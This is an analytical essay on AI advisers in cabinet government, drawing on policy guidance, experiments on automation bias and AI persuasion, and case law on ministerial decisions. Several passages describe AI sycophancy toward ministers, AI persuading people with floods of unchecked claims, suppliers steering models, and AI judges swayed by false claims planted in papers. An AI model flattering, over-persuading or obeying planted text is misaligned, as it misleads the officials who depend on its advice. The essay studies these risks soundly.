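The UK Government's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* turns this position into practical guidance for departments. One of its ten principles is "meaningful human control", under which people must validate any high-risk decision that AI influences and have a plan for stepping in. Most Cabinet decisions would count as high-risk by ordinary standards, but the playbook is written for public bodies and does not bind ministers in Cabinet.

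One reason it gives for caution is that AI systems lack reasoning and contextual awareness. That claim dates from February 2025, and the argument weakens as the software improves. The Institute for Government gives a reason that may last longer. Language models learn from written text, but much of what determines whether a policy succeeds is never written down. An official who wants hospitals to run more efficiently has to know which parts of the system staff are currently gaming, and how doctors and nurses will respond to a change. The think tank expects officials to supply this knowledge and to check that a generated draft fits the elected government's values. It also considers AI's potential benefits too large to ignore.

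The same reasoning applies to assessing results. The data may show every electric bus running on time, while drivers know passengers have stopped using them because the last bus leaves before the factory shift ends. The Institute for Government suggests that officials use some of the time AI saves them to work on the frontline, where they might hear this. Whether the scheme has succeeded also depends on what it was for, which ministers may have disagreed about from the start. On this view, people should judge that without starting from a ready-made conclusion, and software should supply the figures.

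Bulgaria's Ministry of Innovation and Digital Transformation called AI "an adviser, not a ruler" when explaining how its all-AI advisory council differs from Albania's AI minister. The council does not replace the ministry's expert departments, and the ministry says it is not looking for robots to hold public office or carry political responsibility. The council is still an experiment, so the ministry has so far given up little by keeping to this principle.

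Maryam Al Hammadi took a very similar position in Davos, insisting that authority stay with humans. In the UAE Cabinet's account, she also promised full human oversight and described people as the primary decision-makers. However, she was talking about AI in lawmaking, and she spoke more than seven months before the Cabinet launched its AI Advisor.

Enthusiasts for the Emirati model also promise that people will remain in charge. *The UAE has much to gain from an AI-enabled government adviser*, a 2025 opinion article in The National, says the AI "will not vote or replace ministers" and calls it a "strategic co-pilot". In *The Agentic State*, too, human legislators set the goals. Since nearly everyone makes this promise, the two positions are easier to tell apart by comparing what each would have people do.

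The British playbook requires a person to validate each high-risk decision, whereas *The Agentic State* has a person approve a goal and an agent take many decisions in pursuit of it. Officials also face different incentives. Sheikh Mohammed announced in April that the UAE would measure performance across government partly by "speed of adoption", while the playbook tells departments to be open to concluding that AI is the wrong tool for the job. An Emirati official who wants to set aside an AI recommendation may therefore worry about looking slow, whereas a British official can cite written guidance. The playbook also requires central departments to publish details of the algorithmic tools they use in making decisions, but the UAE has released no comparable record for the Cabinet AI Advisor. In practice, British departments may follow their guidance badly, and Emirati ministers may question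 the software closely in private.

Critics of this position doubt that people can do the checking it assigns to them, partly because there is so much to check. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that when an agent takes sequences of actions, an executive may really be approving a policy that covers a class of them. For example, a minister might allow the system to chase any ministry that is more than ten days late and report repeated delays to the prime minister. Nobody would then check each message before it goes out.

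Checking AI advice also takes skill. According to the Institute for Government, junior officials have traditionally built their expertise by gathering evidence and turning it into proposals, work that language models do fastest. The officials who check AI drafts in ten years' time may never have learned to write one themselves. If so, a rule that a person must approve the advice would be a weaker safeguard, because that person would be less able to judge it.

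*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* suggests that where the volume of work leaves people too little time to intervene, they may need to limit what the system can do, and make sure they can reverse its actions, before it starts. They can then examine the policy and any exceptions to it. The playbook similarly asks for thorough testing of chatbots beforehand and regular checks afterwards, because they answer too quickly for anyone to review each reply. On skill, the Institute for Government proposes reserving some basic tasks for junior officials, even if this is less efficient, or having senior officials train them more like apprentices.

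These replies involve a concession, because approving a policy for a class of actions looks much like giving an agent a goal and letting it work. The concession need not be large for the decisions themselves, since a Cabinet deals with a limited number of items at each meeting and ministers could insist on considering the important ones individually. In follow-up, where software might send hundreds of requests a week, people who hold this position would have to rely mainly on limits set in advance.

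### Ministers should keep AI out of their political judgement

Some critics would draw the line earlier, before AI recommends anything on a question of values. Caputo (2026) makes this argument about American federal agencies in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. He distinguishes three kinds of decision: routine cases that officials decide by fixed criteria, such as benefit claims; technical rules, such as air-quality standards; and choices on which reasonable people disagree even when the scientists agree. Examples of the third kind include how much economic disruption to accept in return for lower emissions, and how to weigh privacy against security.

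Caputo argues that science cannot settle choices of that kind because they depend on what people value. In a democracy, the right to impose one answer on everybody comes from the public's authorisation, through elections and legislatures. A technical system has no such authorisation, however capable it is. If it appears to resolve the trade-off anyway, the result is what he calls "values laundering", in which a moral choice looks like a neutral calculation. A report that gives electric buses 82 points and a rail link 76 would be an example if the scoring gave a tonne of carbon more weight than an old person's trip to hospital without disclosing this. The argument would apply equally to a system whose forecasts always came true.

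Caputo thinks AI could make routine government decisions quicker and easier to understand, and the agencies he writes about already report more than 3,600 uses of it. He complains that American regulators recently took three years and had to process 700,000 comments to change one number in an air-quality standard. Even in disputes about values, he would let AI set out the trade-offs and identify who wins and loses under each option, and he objects only to AI making the choice. His objection leaves most government work open to AI, but it applies to much of what reaches a Cabinet, because officials settle routine matters lower down.

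Caputo's argument needs some adjusting for ministers. American agency officials are unelected, so he worries about who authorised them as well as about software. Ministers in a parliamentary system already have the authority to make value judgements, and the danger is that they adopt the machine's instead of making their own. In the UAE, where the public does not elect the Cabinet, the argument from democratic legitimation is weaker. One could argue instead that the rulers chose ministers for their judgement and expect them to use it, but the rulers could presumably decide to trust software too. The National's opinion article relies on a different idea of legitimacy. Citing the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, it calls agility "the new legitimacy" because slow governments lose the public's trust. By that standard, an AI adviser that speeds up the Cabinet makes it more legitimate,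 whereas for Caputo speed could not make up for a missing mandate.

The best-known dispute over a democratic leader's use of AI involved ordinary chatbots. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he often consulted ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat for a second opinion. He would ask what others had done, or whether the government should think the complete opposite. The newspaper Aftonbladet attacked him in an editorial. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT", the Guardian reported that month. She also said that AI cannot give a meaningful opinion on political ideas and only reflects the views of the people who built it. Kristersson's spokesman replied that no security-sensitive information went into the tools and that the prime minister used them to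 get a rough idea.

Dignum made two complaints. The first was that the tools come with no guarantee of reliability, which better tools might one day offer. The second, that Swedes did not vote for the chatbot, would apply however good the tools became, but it also applies to Kristersson's civil servants and to the friends and foreign leaders whose opinions he hears. To single out the chatbot, a critic has to add that a prime minister can ask civil servants about their motives and hold them to their answers, and that official advice normally leaves a record investigators can read later. A private exchange with a commercial chatbot offers much less of this. The criticism is therefore stronger against informal use like Kristersson's than against an official system that keeps a record of its advice.

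Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, argued for this position in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He thought people should not give computers tasks that call for human judgement, even if computers can do them. The philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that algorithms the public cannot follow might improve the results of public decisions and still make them less legitimate, because people could no longer understand or take part in how the decisions were made. His point has less force in a Cabinet than in a court or a planning inquiry, since Cabinet discussions are already secret.

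The case for keeping AI out of political judgement is weakest when it has to say where that judgement begins. Drafting a paper already shapes the choice, so a Cabinet could ban AI from making recommendations and still receive a paper in which a model had dropped the rail link from the list of options. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because any minister with a phone can do what Kristersson did. Political judgement can enter human experts' advice too. Caputo acknowledges that scholars have described scientific advice to governments as a kind of values laundering, which lends political choices the apparent neutrality of science.

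The best answer for Caputo's side is that a rule can be useful without covering everything. Ministers could allow AI to list options and estimate who gains and loses from each, but forbid it to rank them. Such a rule would remove the Cabinet AI Advisor's recommendations and keep most of its impact assessments. It would also make ministers explain why they preferred the buses, since they could not cite the software's recommendation. But it would not stop the wording or order of the options from steering them. Caputo recognises this risk and insists that designers prevent AI from manipulating deliberation by how it frames a choice. That requirement is demanding, and a government would need a way to test whether a system met it.

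### Where the positions part

The first disagreement is about influence. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026), an Emirati news summary of the council's first meeting with its AI platform, says the AI tools "shaped discussion on key public programmes". People who want AI to follow decisions through to delivery would count that as a success. On Caputo's argument, it would be a worry wherever the discussion depended on values, even if the advice was good. Those who want people to decide can accept influence as long as ministers still notice and reject bad advice, so their view would be weakened most if experiments show that ministers do not.

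The three views also differ on when advice becomes a decision. Ilves and colleagues think people keep control if they set the goal and can override the agent. The British playbook puts human approval closer to each decision, and Caputo would not want AI to settle a value-laden choice even if a person approved it afterwards. All three positions fit the statement that "a human decides", but they would differ on whether a minister who approves thirty recommendations in an hour has actually made those decisions.

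They also differ on whether the system that gave the advice should help to judge the results. Supporters of continuous AI want one system to keep a record of everything from the forecast to the outcome. Their critics suspect that a system that recommended the buses would judge the scheme by the same criteria it used to recommend it. In the UAE, people already do both jobs. Sheikh Mansour's council advises the Cabinet on proposals and oversees how federal bodies deliver policies, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026). Whether software makes that arrangement better or worse depends partly on whether models rate their own work higher than they rate the work of others.

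The three views also differ on accountability. Ilves and colleagues would attach a responsible person or institution to every agent. The Bulgarian ministry and Al Hammadi would leave responsibility with the people who decide, as it is now. Critics such as Dignum think an answerable minister is not enough if the opinion the minister defends in parliament came from a company's chatbot. If the bus scheme fails, an opposition politician will want to know who thought it was a good idea, and the minister may be unsure how much of the idea was their own.

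## Does AI advice change what ministers decide?

An AI adviser could change a minister's view of the electric bus scheme without recommending anything. Its summary might leave out the rail link, or put the case for the buses first and the objections last. If it does recommend the buses, a busy minister may simply agree. It might also raise a fact during the meeting just as opinion is turning, or privately tell the minister beforehand what they already think. Researchers have tested versions of most of these effects on civil servants, police officers, army cadets and members of the public. None of the AI experiments described here involved ministers deciding Cabinet business.

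### What reaches the minister, and in what form

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examined how intelligence analysts should present AI-derived findings to the people who act on them. The study was commissioned by GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for senior UK officials and ministers. The researchers interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, mostly from government, and ran a simulated crisis for 16 senior officials.

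Analysts say that time pressure already limits them to a narrow range of sources and that software could search far more widely. Hughes and colleagues warn that software can also narrow the search, because a system tuned to familiar data may keep looking in the same places and miss relevant evidence elsewhere. For the bus scheme, a wide search might find a failed project abroad that no official had heard of, while a narrow one might give the minister an equally tidy summary based on twenty reports about depots and none about trains.

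The timing of advice may also matter, because people tend to give too much weight to the first estimate they hear (anchoring). Hughes and colleagues give the example of an early AI report of an imminent attack that still shapes decision-makers' sense of the threat after human analysts have judged the threat to be lower. They did not measure this effect. In a Cabinet, the equivalent would be an AI cost estimate that reaches ministers before the finance ministry's objections.

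In experiments, wording has affected politicians' choices. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the same decision problems to ordinary citizens and to elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more inclined than the citizens to stick with whichever option was presented as existing policy, and the framing of a choice strongly affected the risks they would take. The experiments did not involve AI, but they suggest that describing diesel buses as "current policy" would make ministers more likely to choose them, whether a person or a program wrote the description.

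A further problem is that language models write equally smoothly about strong and weak evidence. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes the risk that a model produces a fluent policy proposal from evidence too weak to show cause and effect, and that an organisation adopts it without checking. For example, if passenger numbers rose in towns that bought electric buses, a model might conclude that the buses attracted the passengers, even though the same towns had also cut fares. Most Cabinet proposals depend on claims about cause and effect.

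### Whether people follow a recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. Research in aviation and medicine has found it repeatedly, but the evidence from studies of public officials is less clear. For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when told it came from an algorithm.

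The second experiment did find a different bias. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and again it made no difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits what one already believes. Their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. It took place shortly after a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. The researchers think the scandal had made officials more cautious.

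*Just Like I Thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not make officers trust them more.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The size of this bias towards accepting AI suggestions also appears to depend on the task, the design of the software and whether people expect to answer for the result.

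Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. The academy teaches all its cadets about AI, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove this caused the difference. The cadets were also volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

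Hughes and colleagues ran a simulated crisis in January 2024 that came closer to a minister's work. In it, 16 officials had to use made-up findings from a plausible AI classification system to respond to a threat to an election. They examined those findings much more critically than officials normally examine other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to establish why, and they wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret before taking serious action. One admitted they understood too little about AI to feel confident making any decision.

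The officials who understood the technology led the discussion, and the others dropped out of parts of it. The same could happen in a Cabinet. A minister who can ask how a model arrived at its passenger forecast might gain influence over colleagues who know more about buses.

The exercise is encouraging, but the officials knew researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful. Hughes and colleagues also expected decision-makers to ask for less reassurance as they got used to AI. They recommended that analysts give everyone a conclusion in plain language, with technical details available on request, and that experts offer short briefings just before important meetings. Analysts would combine measures of a model's accuracy and consistency into a single confidence rating. That might work well for a question such as whether a foreign state is behind a set of fake accounts,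 but it is less suited to whether to buy the buses, which depends partly on what ministers value.

People can become worse at checking an adviser's work when it has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An adviser that had been right about everything for a year could therefore do the most damage with its first serious mistake. Rejecting good advice is also dangerous, and Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

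These findings suggest that an AI recommendation would have less influence on ministers who already hold a strong opinion. A transport minister who has campaigned for electric buses will probably quote the AI adviser when it agrees with her and look for flaws when it does not. The tourism minister, who has fifteen other items to read and no strong opinion about buses, may go along with the recommendation. If so, the AI adviser would most influence the ministers who are supposed to bring an outside view.

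### Persuasion in conversation

Unlike a written recommendation, a chatbot can reply when a minister objects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this can make, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

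The human persuaders included four world debating champions, who could choose the issues, prepare for them and win up to £1,000. The table shows the change in agreement compared with people who chatted to an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
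| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for a professional canvasser.

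The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

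Some features of the experiments would exaggerate the danger to a Cabinet. The researchers told the AI to persuade, which a government would presumably not do, and the participants were talking to a stranger. The AI's advantage was also slightly smaller with people who knew more about the issue. Ministers would know that they were dealing with software, which the participants were not told, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

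The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. That would make little difference if a Cabinet had signed a contract for the buses the week after the conversation.

The slowed-down AI is the better comparison for prompts during a meeting, such as the questions Abu Dhabi's platform supplies to council members. It was still about as persuasive as a coached champion, so keeping the prompts short might limit their influence without removing it. But a minister in a meeting also hears colleagues respond, and these experiments did not include group discussion.

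Politicians may also react to information differently from the public. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret evidence in randomised survey experiments. The politicians' existing attitudes biased their interpretations, and the bias grew when they received more evidence. So presenting many facts, which can persuade survey participants, might only make a committed minister more stubborn. The two studies used different tasks, and Baekgaard and colleagues did not test conversations, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger when a minister talks to an AI adviser.

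### Advice that agrees with the minister

An AI model can also influence a decision by confirming what a minister already thinks. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear, comes partly from training. Developers ask people to rate answers and then adjust the model to produce answers that score well. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that matched their views over a correct one.

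*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and rated its answers more highly. Personal conflicts are very different from budget decisions, but these ratings show why users may not complain about sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its ChatGPT models because it was too flattering. Developers have worked on sycophancy since then, and none of this evidence establishes how a Cabinet system would behave.

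An AI adviser would have much more opportunity to flatter individual ministers in private conversations than in a written analysis sent to all of them. A prime minister who asks "why is the electric scheme the best option?" reveals which answer they would like. The risk of flattery would grow if the government used ministers' ratings to improve the system, because it would then be training the adviser to please them.

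Bulgaria's innovation ministry hopes that AI will raise questions a human adviser might avoid. That hope is reasonable only if someone checks whether the system's advice depends on the minister's opinion. An official could submit the same bus proposal twice with identical facts, once as a minister who supports it and once as a minister who opposes it, and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Who steers the adviser

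The priorities a government writes into an AI adviser can skew the advice ministers receive, even if the software doesn't flatter anyone. The UAE's system compares each proposal with national priorities and uses only "approved" sources. If an official added an instruction to give particular weight to economic growth, every minister would read assessments that favoured growth from the next meeting onwards. The bus scheme might then rank below a new motorway, though no fact about either had changed. To get the same result by persuasion, the official would have to talk to each minister or adviser in turn, and one of them would probably object.

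Governments are entitled to set priorities for an AI adviser, as they do for human officials, but it matters who sets them and whether the other ministers know. If the prime minister's office alone could change the adviser's instructions, it would control how ministers first saw each proposal as well as what was on the agenda. A simple protection would be to have the full Cabinet approve the instructions and to tell every minister about any change before the next meeting.

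The supplier can steer the system too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company that builds persuasive AI could decide which positions its models will argue for, which would give it power even if everyone had equal access to the model. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, also warn that AI systems may favour their providers' interests, and that a government which depends on one system gives its provider a means of blackmail. These are arguments about incentives, and neither work reports a supplier doing this to a Cabinet. A government could reduce the risk by running the model on its own computers and keeping a second supplier ready, but it would still have limited knowledge of how the company had trained the model.

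Ministries could learn to influence the AI adviser by writing their papers to persuade it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of AI agents that judge other work, found that adding a false claim about the result of an earlier check could change an agent's verdict, even when the agent could inspect the evidence itself. The equivalent in a Cabinet paper might be the sentence "independent reviewers have already confirmed these costs", which a careful finance official would question but an AI adviser might accept.

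The ministry named on a proposal might also affect an AI adviser's assessment. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites research showing that language models used to review academic papers can reproduce biases towards prestigious authors and institutions. A Cabinet adviser could similarly rate a proposal higher if it came from the finance ministry than if the same proposal came from the culture ministry. Removing the ministry's name before the analysis would be an easy way to test this.

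Officials already write with powerful readers in mind, and there is nothing wrong with a ministry learning that the finance ministry wants to see depot costs. AI differs because a ministry could test drafts on it repeatedly. If transport officials had access to the Cabinet's adviser while drafting, they could submit forty versions of the bus paper and send ministers the one that got the most favourable recommendation. A human reviewer would become suspicious long before the fortieth. But the same access would help officials find honest mistakes early, and a ban would take that away. The government could instead record every trial run and tell the Cabinet how many there were.

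### One adviser for every minister

Schmitz and Bryson think that widespread use of similar AI systems could make officials' moral outlooks less varied and leave a bureaucracy less able to resist even lawful "bouts of policy extremism". They draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that civil servants' different outlooks correct and complement one another. One official cares most about rules, another about the person affected, and some will question an instruction or report wrongdoing. Schmitz and Bryson's argument is theoretical and concerns civil services, but it applies at least as well to a Cabinet, because ministers meet partly to disagree.

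If every ministry relies on the same AI adviser, government could review papers less reliably even when the adviser is better than any individual official. Suppose officials in five ministries each read the bus paper, and each has a 30% chance of missing the unfunded depots. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss the problem is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. If all five instead rely on one AI adviser that misses such problems only 10% of the time, that chance rises to one in ten. The true gap would be smaller, because real officials share training and read the same newspapers, so they make some of the same mistakes.

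As Hughes and colleagues recount, the Butler Review of 2004 found that key intelligence judgements before the Iraq war did not properly reflect the limits of the evidence, and it called for a culture that encourages challenge. The Chilcot Inquiry, which reported in 2016, called for thorough collective debate from a range of perspectives. Such debate would be harder to achieve if every minister came to Cabinet with the same AI summary.

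A shared AI adviser could improve some arguments between ministers. They waste time when the transport and finance ministries bring different figures for the same bus scheme, and a common estimate would let them discuss whether the scheme is worth the money. Sharing an adviser is riskier for options, forecasts and recommendations, where disagreement can be informative.

A government could also use AI to create disagreement. Participants in the study by Hughes and colleagues suggested using AI to critique an assessment and offer alternative views, or using one model to challenge another's results. This would work best if the second model was different and drew on different sources. If the original system had no data on where people travel, telling it to argue the other side would still not produce a good case for the train.

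### Human advisers also frame and flatter

Defenders of AI advisers can fairly reply that most of these problems are older than computers. Private secretaries choose which papers ministers see first, officials who want promotion soften bad news, and political aides sometimes flatter. Participants in the Dutch teacher experiments were as willing to take stereotyped advice from a human expert as from an algorithm, and people were responsible for the intelligence failures before the Iraq war. A fair comparison would set AI advice against the advice ministers get now, including its faults.

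One difference between human and AI advisers is that human advisers have rivals. A transport official who favours buses knows that a finance official will read the same paper and would like to find a mistake in it. Ministers can also ask a party colleague, a union leader or a mayor. An AI adviser added to this group would be one more source of advice, and often a useful one, because it could read everything and would have no budget to defend. It would no longer be just one more source if governments used it to replace other ministries' comments, or if those ministries used it to write them.

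British civil servants also work under a code that requires honesty, objectivity and impartiality, and an official who misleads a minister risks their career. Schmitz and Bryson argue that bureaucratic control depends on sensitivity to such penalties, because people care about their rank, income and freedom. A developer can instruct a model to be impartial, but the model loses nothing if it fails. But penalties can also make officials keep quiet, so a model could be franker than an official if its developers had dealt with sycophancy.

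Neither AI systems nor human advisers are clearly better for a minister who wants to question the advice. A minister can ask an AI system thirty follow-up questions at midnight without embarrassment, including ones too basic to put to an expert. Kristersson's question to his chatbots, whether the Swedish government should think the complete opposite, is a good one to put to any adviser. But a model's explanation of its own answer is unreliable, whereas a human official can say who disagreed in the drafting meeting and which figure worries them most. The officials in the simulated crisis considered it essential to have a technical expert in the room to question.

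### Testing the effect on real Cabinet papers

Ministers differ from the participants in these experiments in ways that could make AI advice either more or less influential. They have less time per decision than most participants did, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that people are especially likely to skip checking automated advice when they are mentally overloaded. Ministers also decide many matters outside their own field. But they have staff, strong opinions, and opponents who will look for mistakes. The experiments give good reason to expect some influence, particularly on items a minister has not studied, but they cannot show how large it would be.

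A government with an AI adviser could measure for itself how much the advice influences ministers' decisions. For a year, the system would write a recommendation on every routine Cabinet paper, but ministers would see it only on papers chosen at random. An auditor would keep the other recommendations sealed until the end of the year, then compare how often the Cabinet's decisions matched the recommendations in each group. A high rate of agreement alone would prove little, because ministers might have had good reasons to make the same decisions without the advice. The difference between the groups would show how much seeing the advice changed their decisions.

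The number of papers needed depends on the size of the effect. If decisions matched the sealed advice 70% of the time and the visible advice 80% of the time, the government would need about 290 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If decisions matched the visible advice 90% of the time, about 60 papers in each group would be enough. A Cabinet that takes too few contested decisions could also include those made by its committees or by correspondence.

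A third group of papers could include the AI's facts and options but no recommendation, which would help to separate the effect of the summary from that of the advice. Ministers could also write down a provisional view before seeing the AI's advice, as the West Point cadets did, so that the auditor could see who changed their minds. Reading the AI's advice on one paper might affect how ministers think about the next, which would blur the comparison. Choosing whole meetings at random would reduce this problem but require more meetings. The government would also need to exclude emergencies. It could publish the totals without revealing any individual decision.

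This test would show whether ministers follow the adviser, but not whether they should. To find out whether they notice bad advice, researchers would have to plant mistakes, which nobody should do in real Cabinet papers. They could do it in a simulation with former ministers and senior officials. Each group would receive the bus paper with the cost of the depots left out. Some groups would have one AI adviser, some would have two that used different models and sources, and others would have only the usual comments from other ministries. The researchers would then count how many groups asked about the depots.

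## When does advice become the decision?

Suppose ministers approve the electric buses because their AI adviser recommends them, and nobody has checked the reasoning behind the recommendation. The ministers made the decision in law, but the adviser's assessment determined what they decided. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control held by whoever's judgement determines the outcome.

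Aghion and Tirole's model of authority in firms fits a minister and an adviser fairly well. In the model, a manager learns enough to form her own view of a question with probability E, and her subordinate does so with probability e. The manager follows her own view if she has one. If only the subordinate has a view, she accepts his proposal, because some of the options would be disastrous and she would rather trust him than guess. He therefore decides the question with probability (1 − E) × e. If an AI adviser has a view on every item, e is 1, and a minister who masters 60% of the agenda leaves the adviser in control of the other 40%. If the agenda doubles and she can master only 30% of it, the adviser controls 70% without anyone having delegated anything to it.

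In this model, accepting a proposal unread can be sensible. A minister who knows nothing about depots may do better by following a good adviser than by trusting her instincts. Whether she does depends on how closely the adviser's priorities match hers, and she can only find that out from the items she has studied herself.

### How control moves while the law stays the same

The UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor makes a final recommendation on each topic. Once every paper carries one, ministers can accept it without explanation but have to justify rejecting it. The tourism minister, for example, if she disagreed, would have to explain why she knows better than 32 specialised advisers. She might also worry about looking slow to adopt AI, which will count in ministers' performance assessments, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid reveals new UAE government framework to deploy Agentic AI* (2026).

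Ministers can also lose control of a decision when silence counts as consent. Diplomats have long used such rules. When the pandemic stopped the UN General Assembly from meeting normally in 2020, it adopted decisions by a "silence procedure", under which a draft passed unless a member state objected within a period of at least 72 hours. This works when people negotiate every draft, because they can produce only so many. An AI system could circulate thirty proposals on a Friday evening, each with a recommendation and a Monday deadline. Nobody could tell afterwards which ministers had agreed to the proposals and which had not read them.

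An AI that drafts the minutes can also change a decision by recording a condition as a task. If the finance minister supports the buses "once we have a price for the depots" and the AI's draft records only that her ministry will report on depot costs, the transport ministry can sign the contract before the price is known. An official who sat through the discussion would probably notice the change, but someone checking forty draft minutes against an automatic transcript might not, since every word in the draft has some basis in what ministers said.

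Even an accurate minute leaves terms to define, and the definition can change who benefits. Suppose the Cabinet agrees to start with "the towns that need buses most". In one town, 8,000 of the 40,000 residents have no car, and in another, 3,000 of the 6,000 have none. The larger town gets priority if need means the number of people without a car, and the smaller one does if it means their share of the population. Schmitz and Bryson list making vague legislation specific as one of the tasks for which bureaucracies rely on human discretion. If an AI system chose the measure, ministers might see only the resulting list of towns.

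Schmitz and Bryson argue that gaps in responsibility come from design decisions and are not an inevitable effect of AI. Their argument also applies to Cabinet, where a government could require each minister to reply before a proposal passes, have a person who attended the meeting write the minute, and send any definition that changes who benefits back to the responsible minister. Each of these steps takes time, and the government bought the system to save time.

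### What Carltona and Pintarich leave open

English law has long accepted that ministers do not personally make most of the decisions that bear their name. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food manufacturer challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because an official, not the minister, had dealt with the matter. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to them all, so an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own. The minister answers for it to Parliament, and would also have to answer for giving important work to someone too junior.

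The principle has limits. In *R v Adams* (2020) the UK Supreme Court held that a 1972 power to detain suspects in Northern Ireland without trial had required the secretary of state's personal consideration. It quashed two convictions of the politician Gerry Adams because a junior minister had made the order to detain him. Parliament legislated in 2023 to undo the ruling's effect on such orders.

*Carltona* concerns who may decide when the minister does not. A minister advised by AI still makes the decision, at least on paper, so there is no delegation for the principle to permit or forbid. There is some case for extending the principle to software by treating the AI adviser as a very fast official, since a minister can choose software and answer for the choice. But Lord Greene was describing people who work under a minister's authority and can exercise judgement on the minister's behalf,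 and he had no reason to consider machines.

A less famous English case, *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), comes closer. A company wanted to extract gravel from farmland, and the housing minister refused permission, citing his policy of releasing such land for mineral working only if the agriculture minister did not object. The court quashed the refusal because he had, in effect, let another minister decide. A Cabinet with a written rule of approving whatever its AI adviser recommends might be open to a similar challenge, at least where a statute gave the power to a particular minister. But the housing minister lost because he had stated his policy in the decision letter, and a court would have no such statement to rely on if a minister simply got into the habit of agreeing with the AI.

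In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer keyed details into a template, and a computer generated a letter telling Mr Pintarich that he could settle his debt, apparently including the interest, with a lump sum of about A$839,000. He paid it. The tax office later claimed more interest, arguing that nobody had decided to waive it. The Full Court of Australia's Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion that no officer had reached, so it was not a decision.

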